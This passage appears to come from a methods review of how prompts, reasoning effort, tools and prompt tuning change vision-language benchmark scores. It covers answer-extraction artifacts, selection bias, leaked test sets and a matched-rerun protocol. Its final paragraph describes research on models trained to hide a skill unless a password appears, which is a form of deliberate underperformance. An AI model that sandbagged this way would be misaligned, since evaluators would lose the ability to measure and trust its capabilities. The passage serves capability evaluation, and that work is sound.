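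At every model size, the thinking versions scored higher than the instruct versions on mathematics and questions about several images, but lower on reading text and detecting objects. Jin and colleagues found much the same pattern when they prompted models to reason. On counting, neither version was consistently better. The 11-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model was measured against an oddly low instruct score of 80.5%, compared with 88.4% for the 2-billion-parameter instruct version.

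These differences don't measure the effect of prompting, because the thinking versions had extra training on long written solutions, much of it on science and mathematics. That training could have made them worse at reading text, whether or not they reason about a particular image. The instruct versions are also not a direct-answering baseline. The largest one solved 74.7% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which it could hardly have done without writing out steps.

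### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models are trained to think step by step, so a prompt asking them to do so is largely unnecessary. Evaluators mainly choose how much the model reasons, using an effort level or token budget that developers let users set. The Qwen Team's comparison includes three reasoning models from other companies, each at two settings. An asterisk marks a figure that the team took from a technical report instead of its own tests.

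| Benchmark | GPT-5, minimal (%) | GPT-5, high (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget of 128 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking (%) | Claude Opus 4.1, not thinking (%) | Claude Opus 4.1, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 43.0 | 84.1 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| MMMU | 74.4* | 84.2* | 80.9 | 81.7* | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 62.7* | 78.4* | 71.2 | 68.8* | 60.7 | 64.8 |
| ChartQA | 59.1 | 59.7 | 62.6 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
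| OCRBench | 78.7 | 81.0 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

More reasoning raised GPT-5's MathVerse score by 41 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 2.5. This doesn't show that GPT-5 benefits more from reasoning in general, because the models' low settings are not equivalent. Gemini has a small reasoning budget even at its low setting, and a model with its thinking mode off may write out steps in its reply. GPT-5's low score may also understate what it can do without long reasoning, since the older GPT-4o scored 50.2% on MathVerse in Chen and colleagues' table.

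The ChartQA row looks wrong for a different reason. GPT-5 scored about 60% at both settings, while GPT-4o scored 85.7% in the same earlier table. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at reading charts. More likely, the scoring program rejects the format of its answers, which extra reasoning would not fix. Gemini's 21-point rise could also come partly from a change in answer format.

Gemini's reported MMMU-Pro score is 2.4 points lower at higher thinking effort than at lower effort. The higher-effort score comes from a technical report and the lower-effort one from the Qwen Team, so the gap may reflect different prompts or scoring.

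The models also had different frame limits in the video tests. The Qwen Team allowed its own models up to 2,048 frames per video. It capped Gemini 2.5 Pro at 512, GPT-5 at 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 100 because of limits on resources and on access to those models. The team acknowledges that the comparison may not be fully fair.

*Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes effort as the main control over the balance between intelligence, speed and cost. It lists five effort levels, from low to max, and warns that the same level name does not mean the same amount of thinking in different models. Token counts are therefore a better basis for comparison than the names of effort levels. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis includes the effort level in the model's label and reports that the model generated 275 million tokens on its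 set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

### Image tools

For the newest models, access to tools can matter far more than the wording of a prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the models with and without tools, at maximum effort in both cases. With tools, a model can crop images and can write and run code in a computing environment that contains the file.

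Chartography has 100 questions about specialised charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model writes code that reproduces a mechanical part from pictures. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the resulting solid overlaps with the correct one. GDP.pdf has 100 professional tasks based on long documents.

| Benchmark | Tools | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
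|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (%) | No | 29.6 | 36.6 | 42.6 |
| | Yes | 83.0 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (overlap) | No | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.437 |
| | Yes | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (%) | No | 83.4 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| | Yes | 85.5 | 87.1 | 85.1 |

Tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on the first two benchmarks and did not change it on the third. By comparison, answering step by step added 12.3 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MMMU-Pro, the largest credible gain from prompting on images described so far. Unlike written reasoning, cropping can recover fine detail and code can measure positions on a chart directly. In BenchCAD, the model can also render the part it has designed and compare it with the pictures. Anthropic finds that working on images with code can be much more cost-effective than thinking alone.

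The tools also changed the models' ranking. Fable 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 on BenchCAD without tools and much worse with them. On GDP.pdf, Fable 5.1 came first without tools and last with them, though the differences are small. Anthropic averaged each score over five runs, which reduces the effect of variation between replies but not the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks.

The comparisons with other companies' models are less well matched. For Chartography, Anthropic used scores published by the benchmark's maker, Surge AI, for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium effort, both without tools. The comparable score for Fable 5.1 is therefore its 42.6% without tools, not its 86.2% with tools, though Gemini's effort level still differs from Fable's.

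Anthropic discloses several changes to the benchmarks. For BenchCAD, it corrected a prompt error that had swapped the camera positions, accepted an additional form of output, and scored the last block of code in a reply instead of the first. For GDP.pdf, it replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems, according to the benchmark's creators.

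The system card's multimodal section omits the wording of the question prompts and any scores with thinking turned off. Readers can't use it to calculate the gain from prompting, or to tell how much of the benefit of tools comes from cropping and how much from code. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and lists vision among the model's improvements in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

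Two scores can also differ in both tool use and reasoning mode. On V*, a test of fine visual detail, the largest Qwen3-VL scored 93.7% in its instruct version with tools and 85.9% in its thinking version without them. The Qwen Team says tools add about 5 points on V*, less than the 7.8-point difference between these scores. Thinking could have lowered the score by the remaining amount, but the results table has no score for the instruct version without tools or the thinking version with them.

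### A model that chooses when to look again

A fixed effort level applies to easy and hard questions alike. In January 2026, Diao, Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose its own effort level for each question, in *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization*. They use "overthinking" to mean long reasoning on questions that need little of it, which wastes time and can introduce errors.

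They ran Qwen2.5-VL on about 790,000 questions and had GPT-4 sort its wrong answers into failures of perception and failures of reasoning. Perception failures were more than twice as common. They then added a small network, the controller, to the model. For each token, the controller receives the model's internal state, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token and a summary of the image. It picks one of three paths:

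- The fast path continues as the original model would.
- The perception path consults the visual features again.
- The reasoning path reconsiders the recent text without writing anything.

Reinforcement learning trains the controller to maximise

R = R_task + 0.1 × R_cost + 0.2 × R_cal

R_task is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. R_cost is a penalty for each use of a slow path. R_cal penalises confidence in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and uncertainty in reasoning that leads to a right one, so that uncertainty becomes a useful sign that the model should slow down.

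The next table compares the resulting model, GPRO-7B, with the original model and with FAST-7B, an earlier method that adjusts only the length of the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | FAST-7B (%) | GPRO-7B (%) | Average tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average tokens, GPRO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 25.6 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 443 | 196 |
| MathVerse | 46.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 389 | 188 |
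| MathVista | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 189 | 115 |
| DynaMath | 58.0 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 273 | 159 |

GPRO-7B was more accurate than the original model while generating roughly half as much text, although FAST-7B scored higher on MathVerse. On MATH-Vision, the controller chose the fast path for 73% of tokens, the slow perception path for 17% and the slow reasoning path for 10%. The shorter replies overstate the savings in computation, because the token count doesn't include the extra computation both slow paths use.

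Removing the perception path lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on MATH-Vision and 4.4 on MathVerse, while removing the reasoning path lowered it by 1.7 on each. Diao and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. However, without the perception path the model scored 44.3% on MathVerse, below the original model's 46.9%, so some of the loss may come from removing a part that the model had learned to depend on. The perception path also works with features the encoder has already produced, so unlike a cropping tool, it can't recover detail the encoder missed.

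### Inferences and matched reruns

A published score shows what a model achieved with a particular setup. If the same team also reports the model's score with only one thing changed, the difference is good evidence of that change's effect. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with and without tools provides such evidence for the set of tools as a whole, and InternVL2.5's two MMMU scores provide it for the prompt as a whole.

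Evaluators usually need to rerun a benchmark to show that one company's model is better at visual perception or reasoning than another's. They have to give both models the same questions, images, prompt and tools, with the same image resolution and number of video frames, then collect the same number of replies and score them the same way. Effort levels have no common scale, so it makes more sense to test each model at several levels and compare accuracy at similar token use or cost.

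An evaluator needs four scores per model to separate the effect of reasoning from that of tools, one for each combination of the two turned on or off. To test whether a step-by-step prompt still helps a reasoning model, the evaluator should compare scores with and without that prompt, keeping everything else the same, including the effort level and tools.

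## Telling elicited capability from prompt tuning

Running a benchmark twice with only the prompt changed can show that the prompt raised the score, but not why. The model may have used an ability that direct answering had hidden. Or the new prompt may have put the answers in a format that the scoring program parses more reliably. The evaluator may also have tried many wordings and kept the one that happened to score highest, or written instructions that suit only one benchmark. Researchers have run into all of these problems, on text as well as on images.

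### Extraction phrases

StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, produced one of the larger gains in the original zero-shot chain-of-thought experiments. Kojima and colleagues tested direct answering by putting "The answer (Yes or No) is" after each question, and text-davinci-002 scored 12.7%. When they used chain-of-thought and put almost the same phrase after the reasoning, the model scored 54.8%, a gain of 42 points. When they dropped the words in brackets from both phrases, direct answering scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought scored 52.3%, a loss of two points.

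Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so 12.7% can't reflect the model's capability. The scoring program took the first "yes" or "no" in the output, and the model probably often wrote neither after the longer phrase. Much of the gain on Coin Flip, also a yes-or-no task, disappeared in the same way.

| Dataset | Gain with a phrase that names the answer format (points) | Gain with the plain phrase (points) |
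|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | +42.1 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | +78.6 | +34.0 |
| MultiArith | +61.0 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | +30.3 | +28.0 |
| Date Understanding | +18.2 | +28.2 |

The arithmetic gains hardly depend on the phrase, which makes them much better evidence of elicitation. Neither phrase is fair to both methods on every dataset. On Date Understanding, the plain phrase increased the gain because it lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 33.6% for direct answering but only from 67.5% to 61.8% for chain-of-thought.

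Answer extraction has caused even bigger distortions with images. In *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023) used a small language model to cut each reply down to a short answer before scoring. On A-OKVQA, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA, which tends to write long replies, from 0.38% to 50.71%. Adding text-only worked examples to the prompt mainly taught Kosmos-2, a small vision-language model, to answer briefly. The examples raised its score by 16.3 points under the usual scoring but by only 0.5 points when its replies were shortened first.

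A more recent case involves recognising emotions in photographs of faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with one prompt and 0.432 with another, on an agreement scale where 0 is chance. It named 25 emotions for every face with the first prompt and about five with the second. The prompts differed in the number of emotions they called for, their examples and their output format, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered most. But a reader who saw only the first score would conclude that the model couldn't recognise emotions at all.

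### Instructions that differ in more than reasoning

In their medical comparison, Wu and colleagues tested a prompt asking for "a single word or phrase" against one asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer of any length. If the reference answer to a question about a scan is "pneumonia", a model given the first prompt will probably write that one word. Given the second, the same model might reason for a paragraph and then box "signs consistent with pneumonia in the right lung", which a program that compares strings may mark wrong.

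Wu and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They allowed 8,192 tokens per reply, so few replies can have been cut off, and they averaged three runs. The comparison lacks two prompts, one asking for a direct answer in a box and the other for reasoning followed by a single word or phrase in a box. These would keep the answer format the same whether or not the model reasoned.

A mismatch between the two prompts can also favour chain-of-thought, as the extra advice in InternVL2.5's reasoning prompt may have done. The direction of the error therefore depends on the prompts, and a reader has to see both in full to judge it.

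### How much wording matters

Awal and colleagues were among the first to systematically compare prompts for visual question answering. Their comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the eight models they tested, including four versions of BLIP-2, were poor at following instructions. They tried five question templates, ranging from the bare question to one with a task description and the labels "Question" and "Answer". Without those labels, OpenFlamingo and the two BLIP-2 models built on the OPT language model scored 0% on nearly every dataset. For the other models that could answer with any template, the best and worst templates differed by 1.8 to 5.4 points on average, and the best template varied by model.

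They also added captions to the prompt. The most useful ones came from PromptCap, a separate model that reads the question before it describes the image. With these captions, one version of BLIP-2 improved from 64.2% to 70.7% on VQAv2. But its language model scored 69.1% with the caption and no image. Most of what the caption added was therefore information PromptCap had extracted from the image, so the higher score doesn't show that BLIP-2 already had an ability that earlier prompts had failed to elicit.

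Chain-of-thought lowered scores, even though Awal and colleagues reported the better of two reasoning templates. On A-OKVQA, the largest BLIP-2 model fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, and LLaVA from 52.7% to 45.6%. Sampling 30 chains of reasoning and taking a vote brought BLIP-2 back to 54.5%, about the same as its score with one direct answer.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) is the broadest test on later models. It covers 61 prompts and ten models on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and the video benchmark MVBench, and reports that small prompt changes could move accuracy by up to 15%. The baseline prompt asks only for the option letter. The paper also reports a trimmed mean for each model, which is its average accuracy across prompts after dropping the highest and lowest tenth.

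| Model, on MMMU-Pro with four options | Baseline prompt (%) | Trimmed mean of the prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6 | 33.1 |

InternVL2.5-38B beats GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the baseline prompt and by 0.1 with the trimmed mean. The measured gain from a prompt is just as sensitive to this choice. Almost any reasonable prompt looks like an improvement for GPT-4o and a setback for the small InternVL model when compared with the baseline.

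Some of this variation comes from models following instructions rather than from a weakness in the models. One prompt told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details, and it cut the accuracy of the two closed models by about half. Extraction errors are not the main cause of the variation, at least for the two models that Ismithdeen and colleagues checked by hand on MMStar, where their program extracted the right letter more than 99% of the time.

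Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts don't help open models. However, the example prompt they print includes instructions to think step by step and then to respond only with the letter of the best choice. A model that follows the second instruction writes no steps, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of written reasoning. The closed models did better when a prompt allowed them to reason.

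With text models, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of the prompt on each of six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points when scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, but only half a point when a second model judged the written replies. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, scores from a program that recognised equivalent formulas were as stable as the judge's.

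Total scores can stay stable across prompts even when individual answers change. When people marked replies to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. When a language model does the marking, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions changed 43.3% of the models' rank positions on SQuAD v2, a reading test, but none on MT-Bench, a set of dialogues. Evaluators should therefore finalize the judge's prompt before seeing any scores.

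The wording of the questions themselves also affects scores. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in a benchmark about several views of a scene. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score rose from 373 to 384, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 529 to 473, which shrank Qwen2.5-VL's lead by more than 40%.

### Picking the best of several prompts

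Reporting only the best prompt's score overstates its accuracy, even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose an evaluator tries 16 prompts on 500 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt would look about 4 points better than it is.

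In practice the errors are not independent, because all 16 prompts face the same questions. A batch that happens to be easy raises every score and favours none of them. If p is the accuracy, N the number of questions and ρ the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, then

expected excess ≈ c × √(p(1 − p) / N) × √(1 − ρ)

where c depends on the number of prompts. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.3 for 61.

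An evaluator can estimate ρ from the share of questions, d, on which one prompt gets the answer right and the other gets it wrong. For two equally accurate prompts,

d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

If two prompts each score 50% and one is right where the other is wrong on 20% of the questions, their results have a correlation of 0.6. Picking the best of 16 equally good prompts would overstate accuracy by 4 points if their results were independent, but by 2.5 points at this correlation. If the prompts differ on only 5% of the questions, the excess falls to about 1.3 points.

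An excess of this size could explain many of the gains reported for visual prompts, which are often between two and five points, but not the differences of tens of points between the trigger sentences of 2022. The excess also matters less when a developer reports the higher of only two scores.

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of a gain remains on the second set. They had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five text benchmarks, in up to three rounds, and usually kept the revision with the best score on a validation set. Across 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions but 5.2 points on new test questions, so about a third of the gain did not carry over.

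| Benchmark and model | Change on validation questions (points) | Change on test questions (points) | Test answers corrected | Test answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (legal evidence), GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| IFBench (following instructions), GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
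| PUPA (privacy), GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

The Hearsay validation set had only 25 questions, so the 12-point gain came from three of them. But the last two rows show that some tuned prompts work just as well on new questions. A gain from tuning on a benchmark can therefore be real, but it is hard to trust without a separate test.

In another experiment, Mitra and Mahmud let GPT-5 see the test questions while it revised the prompt. Accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when GPT-5 could not see them. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a related risk with factual questions, where an optimiser can memorise answers from its training examples. Its protocol therefore tests the finished prompt on topics that the optimiser never saw.

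### Automatic search for visual prompts

A program can try far more wordings than a person can. Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown (2025), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models*, borrowed the idea of natural selection. Their program keeps a population of prompts for one task and repeats four steps:

1. It picks two prompts at random and scores both on a small batch of questions.
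2. A language model rewrites the winner, following an instruction such as a request to change its strategy.
3. The rewritten prompt replaces the loser.
4. The program also revises the rewriting instructions, so the way it searches can change over time.

Accuracy counts for 75% of a prompt's fitness. The other 25% is a second model's rating of the prompt's clarity and relevance, which discourages nonsense that happens to score well. If a prompt leads the model to output a request for a tool, such as one that crops the image, another model writes the Python code and the program runs it.

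The tests used GPT-4o mini on nine tasks from MathVista, M3CoT and GeoBench-VLM, a benchmark of satellite images.

| Task | Direct answering (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) | Evolved prompt (%) | Evolved prompt with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions | 49.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| Questions about figures | 58.6 | 60.1 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Mathematical word problems | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
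| Geometry | 37.8 | 39.1 | 35.2 | 42.1 |
| Theory | 6.1 | 9.0 | 6.3 | No tools used |
| Physical common sense | 42.6 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 61.7 |
| Counting damaged buildings | 21.5 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| Classifying crops | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Detecting changes in farm ponds | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 20.2 |

Without tools, the evolved prompts beat direct answering by an average of 1.4 points. "Let's think step by step" beat direct answering by 1.3 points without any prompt search, and did better than the evolved prompt on four of the nine tasks. With tools, the evolved prompts' average gain was 7.2 points, so most of the improvement depended on running code on the image. The table has no column for a simple prompt with the same tools, so it doesn't show how much the evolved wording contributed to the larger gain.

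Bharthulwar and colleagues describe tool use as emerging from the search, but some of the strategy came from the researchers themselves. They report improving the rewriting instructions to encourage tool use, and their starting prompts already suggested dividing the image into segments and drawing boxes around objects.

Each prompt was tuned on some of a task's questions and tested on the others, which protects against memorised answers and lucky selection. In a separate check with a smaller model, 20% to 30% of the questions about damaged buildings were enough to find a good prompt for the rest. Splitting the questions this way doesn't test whether a prompt helps on another task, since each task had its own prompt and prompts were not swapped between tasks.

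A larger study by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, addresses several of these weaknesses. They compared their optimiser with five others on 12 visual datasets. Each optimiser used 150 questions to revise the prompt and 150 to choose between revisions, and was then scored on a full test set. Most optimisers use only the question, the wrong answer and the right one. The new method also has a second vision-language model describe the images that the first model got wrong, without access to either answer, and then look for recurring mistakes.

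The resulting prompts read like checklists. For ChartQA, the prompt asks the model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. On the eight main datasets, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0% with these prompts, 72.0% with the next best optimiser's and 70.3% with those from TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism. To test whether longer feedback explained the difference, Liu and colleagues gave the optimiser the same amount of extra text but no access to the images. The average was then 71.9%, so about a third of the improvement over TextGrad did not require seeing the images.

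Other optimisers sometimes made things worse. For TextVQA, which tests reading, TextGrad produced an instruction to ignore any text the model can't verify by looking. Over three runs on ChartQA, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 25.1% with prompts from the optimiser OPRO (standard deviation 28.4 points), compared with at least 75% with every other method.

The results table has no row for the starting prompt, so a reader can compare optimisers but can't calculate how much tuning improved the score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 54% and 60% on ChartQA across all the tuned prompts, while its direct-answer score in the earlier comparison of single charts was 83.4%. Differences in scoring or setup evidently affect the results more than prompt tuning does.

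Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B with prompts they had tuned on three other models. It averaged 71.5% to 73.1%, lower than with its own prompts but higher than with TextGrad's. This suggests that the checklists contain useful advice about the tasks. However, they used each prompt only on the dataset it was made for, so the test can't show whether the advice applies to charts in general or only to ChartQA.

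Prompts don't transfer reliably between models either. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned on, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt tuned on a different model helped all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

The few direct tests of whether prompts transfer between tasks used text tasks. *TextReg* (2026) tuned prompts on three tasks and tested them on others. On those other tasks, prompts from existing optimisers often did worse than an untuned chain-of-thought prompt, and with one small model a common optimiser did worse on all six datasets. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another, and attributes this to a mismatch between the kind of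 edit and the kind of task rather than to chance. If so, testing on more questions from the same benchmark would not reveal the problem.

### A test that separates the two

An evaluator who wants to know whether a step-by-step prompt elicits a capability could combine the best parts of these studies.

1. **Match everything except the reasoning.** Both prompts should ask for the same form of answer in the same place, with the same limit on tokens, tools and image resolution. A third prompt with only the new formatting instructions would measure the effect of format by itself.
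2. **Choose the prompts on separate questions.** The direct prompt deserves as many attempts as the reasoning prompt. Otherwise the comparison measures effort.
3. **Use several paraphrases of each prompt.** The evaluator should report the average and the range.
4. **Compare answers question by question.** The number of corrected and spoiled answers shows whether the difference could be due to chance.
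5. **Repeat the test without the images.** A gain that remains must come from the text.
6. **Score each tuned prompt on other benchmarks.**

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) is a good example of the third step. It averages each vision-language model's ratings over five versions of the prompt and corrects its paired tests for the number of comparisons, while noting that an average can hide the behaviour of a single prompt. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) vary the images as well as the wording. However, a result averaged over prompts may still not hold on another benchmark. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) averaged the probability of "unsafe" over 15 prompts. This predicted better than a constant guess for six of seven models on one benchmark, but for only two on a second.

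The fourth step uses McNemar's test. If a prompt corrects R answers and spoils G, and it really makes no difference, each changed answer is equally likely to go either way. The evaluator then calculates

z = (R − G) / √(R + G)

and treats a value above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. The earlier example of a prompt that corrects 30 answers and spoils 20 gives z = 1.4, so a five-point gain on 200 questions is weak evidence. In Mitra and Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 Mini's 12 corrected and two spoiled answers on IFBench give z = 2.7. Small gains need large benchmarks. If two prompts differ on 20% of questions, an evaluator needs about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points.

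Awal and colleagues ran the image control by giving models a caption and replacing the image with zeros. LLaVA fell from 51.2% to 38.0% on A-OKVQA, but Kosmos-2 fell only from 43.6% to 41.8%, so its score with captions is a poor measure of its visual ability. The control is most useful when the evaluator runs it with both prompts. If chain-of-thought adds five points with the image and four without it, most of the gain does not depend on the image.

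The last step needs benchmarks that vary in how closely they resemble the one used for tuning. Suppose an evaluator tunes a prompt on ChartQA, then scores it on CharXiv, which also has charts, and on SLAKE, which has medical images. These invented gains show three possible outcomes.

| What the prompt does | ChartQA | CharXiv | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one benchmark | +8 | 0 | −1 |
| Brings out chart reading | +8 | +6 | 0 |
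| Brings out a more general ability | +8 | +6 | +5 |

Only the first outcome suggests that the prompt merely fits the test. An improvement on charts from advice about reading axes can be real even though the same advice can't help with a scan. A full version would have a row for each benchmark's tuned prompt, plus one for an untuned prompt such as "Let's think step by step". The evaluator should keep each benchmark's own answer format in every row, or a prompt that asks for a number will fail on yes-or-no questions just because it asks for the wrong kind of answer.

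Among visual prompts, Compositional Chain-of-Thought has come closest to being tested this way. It improved results on Winoground and WHOOPS! but worsened them on VAGUE. This pattern is more consistent with the prompt helping models describe relations between objects than with it improving visual reasoning in general.

### The case for tuning to each task

Someone who wants to know the most a model can do may object that this test is too strict. People who misuse a model, or simply depend on it, will rewrite their prompt until it works for their task rather than settle for an average one. An evaluator who doesn't do the same will underestimate the model, which is worse than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous. Some methods also need tuning to work at all. Zhou and colleagues expected each new type of problem to need its own decomposition prompt, so a generic one is a poor test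 of least-to-most prompting.

The objection is right that a tuned score can establish a lower bound on capability. A score of 75% on chart questions that weren't used to choose the prompt shows that the model can do at least that well on such questions, even if the prompt helps with nothing else. The trimmed mean in *Promptception* would be the wrong figure here because it deliberately excludes the best results.

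An evaluator who tunes prompts to find a model's upper limit still needs separate test questions. Mitra and Mahmud obtained 95.3% by leaking the test set, so that score is not an estimate of the best a user could achieve with new questions. A prompt can also supply part of the answer, for example by including a caption from a better model or the rule for scoring an ambiguous question. This makes the result misleading unless a real user would have the same information.

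Comparing models calls for more caution because a prompt tuned on one model may harm another, as the chess results show. Each model therefore needs its own prompt search with the same budget. Unequal tuning can distort the comparison. For example, ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 disappeared when ViperGPT no longer had modules chosen for each benchmark.

Transfer also matters more to a safety evaluator than the objection suggests. Evaluators often can't test the harmful task itself, so they use a benchmark as a stand-in. If a prompt works only on the benchmark, the score is weak evidence of whether the model can or can't do the harmful task. The sensible course is to tune separately for each task, report the tuned score beside the plain-prompt score, and claim a general ability only when the gain also appears on related benchmarks.

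Even a thorough search for prompts can miss an ability. Researchers have studied this by training models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Because they know what the model can do with the password, they can measure how much of the skill other methods recover. Ordinary prompts may recover little of it, while a small amount of further training on good examples often recovers much of it. These models are artificial, and an ordinary model that fails a chart question probably has no such password, but the experiments do show that a failed search for prompts is weaker evidence of inability than a successful one is of ability.
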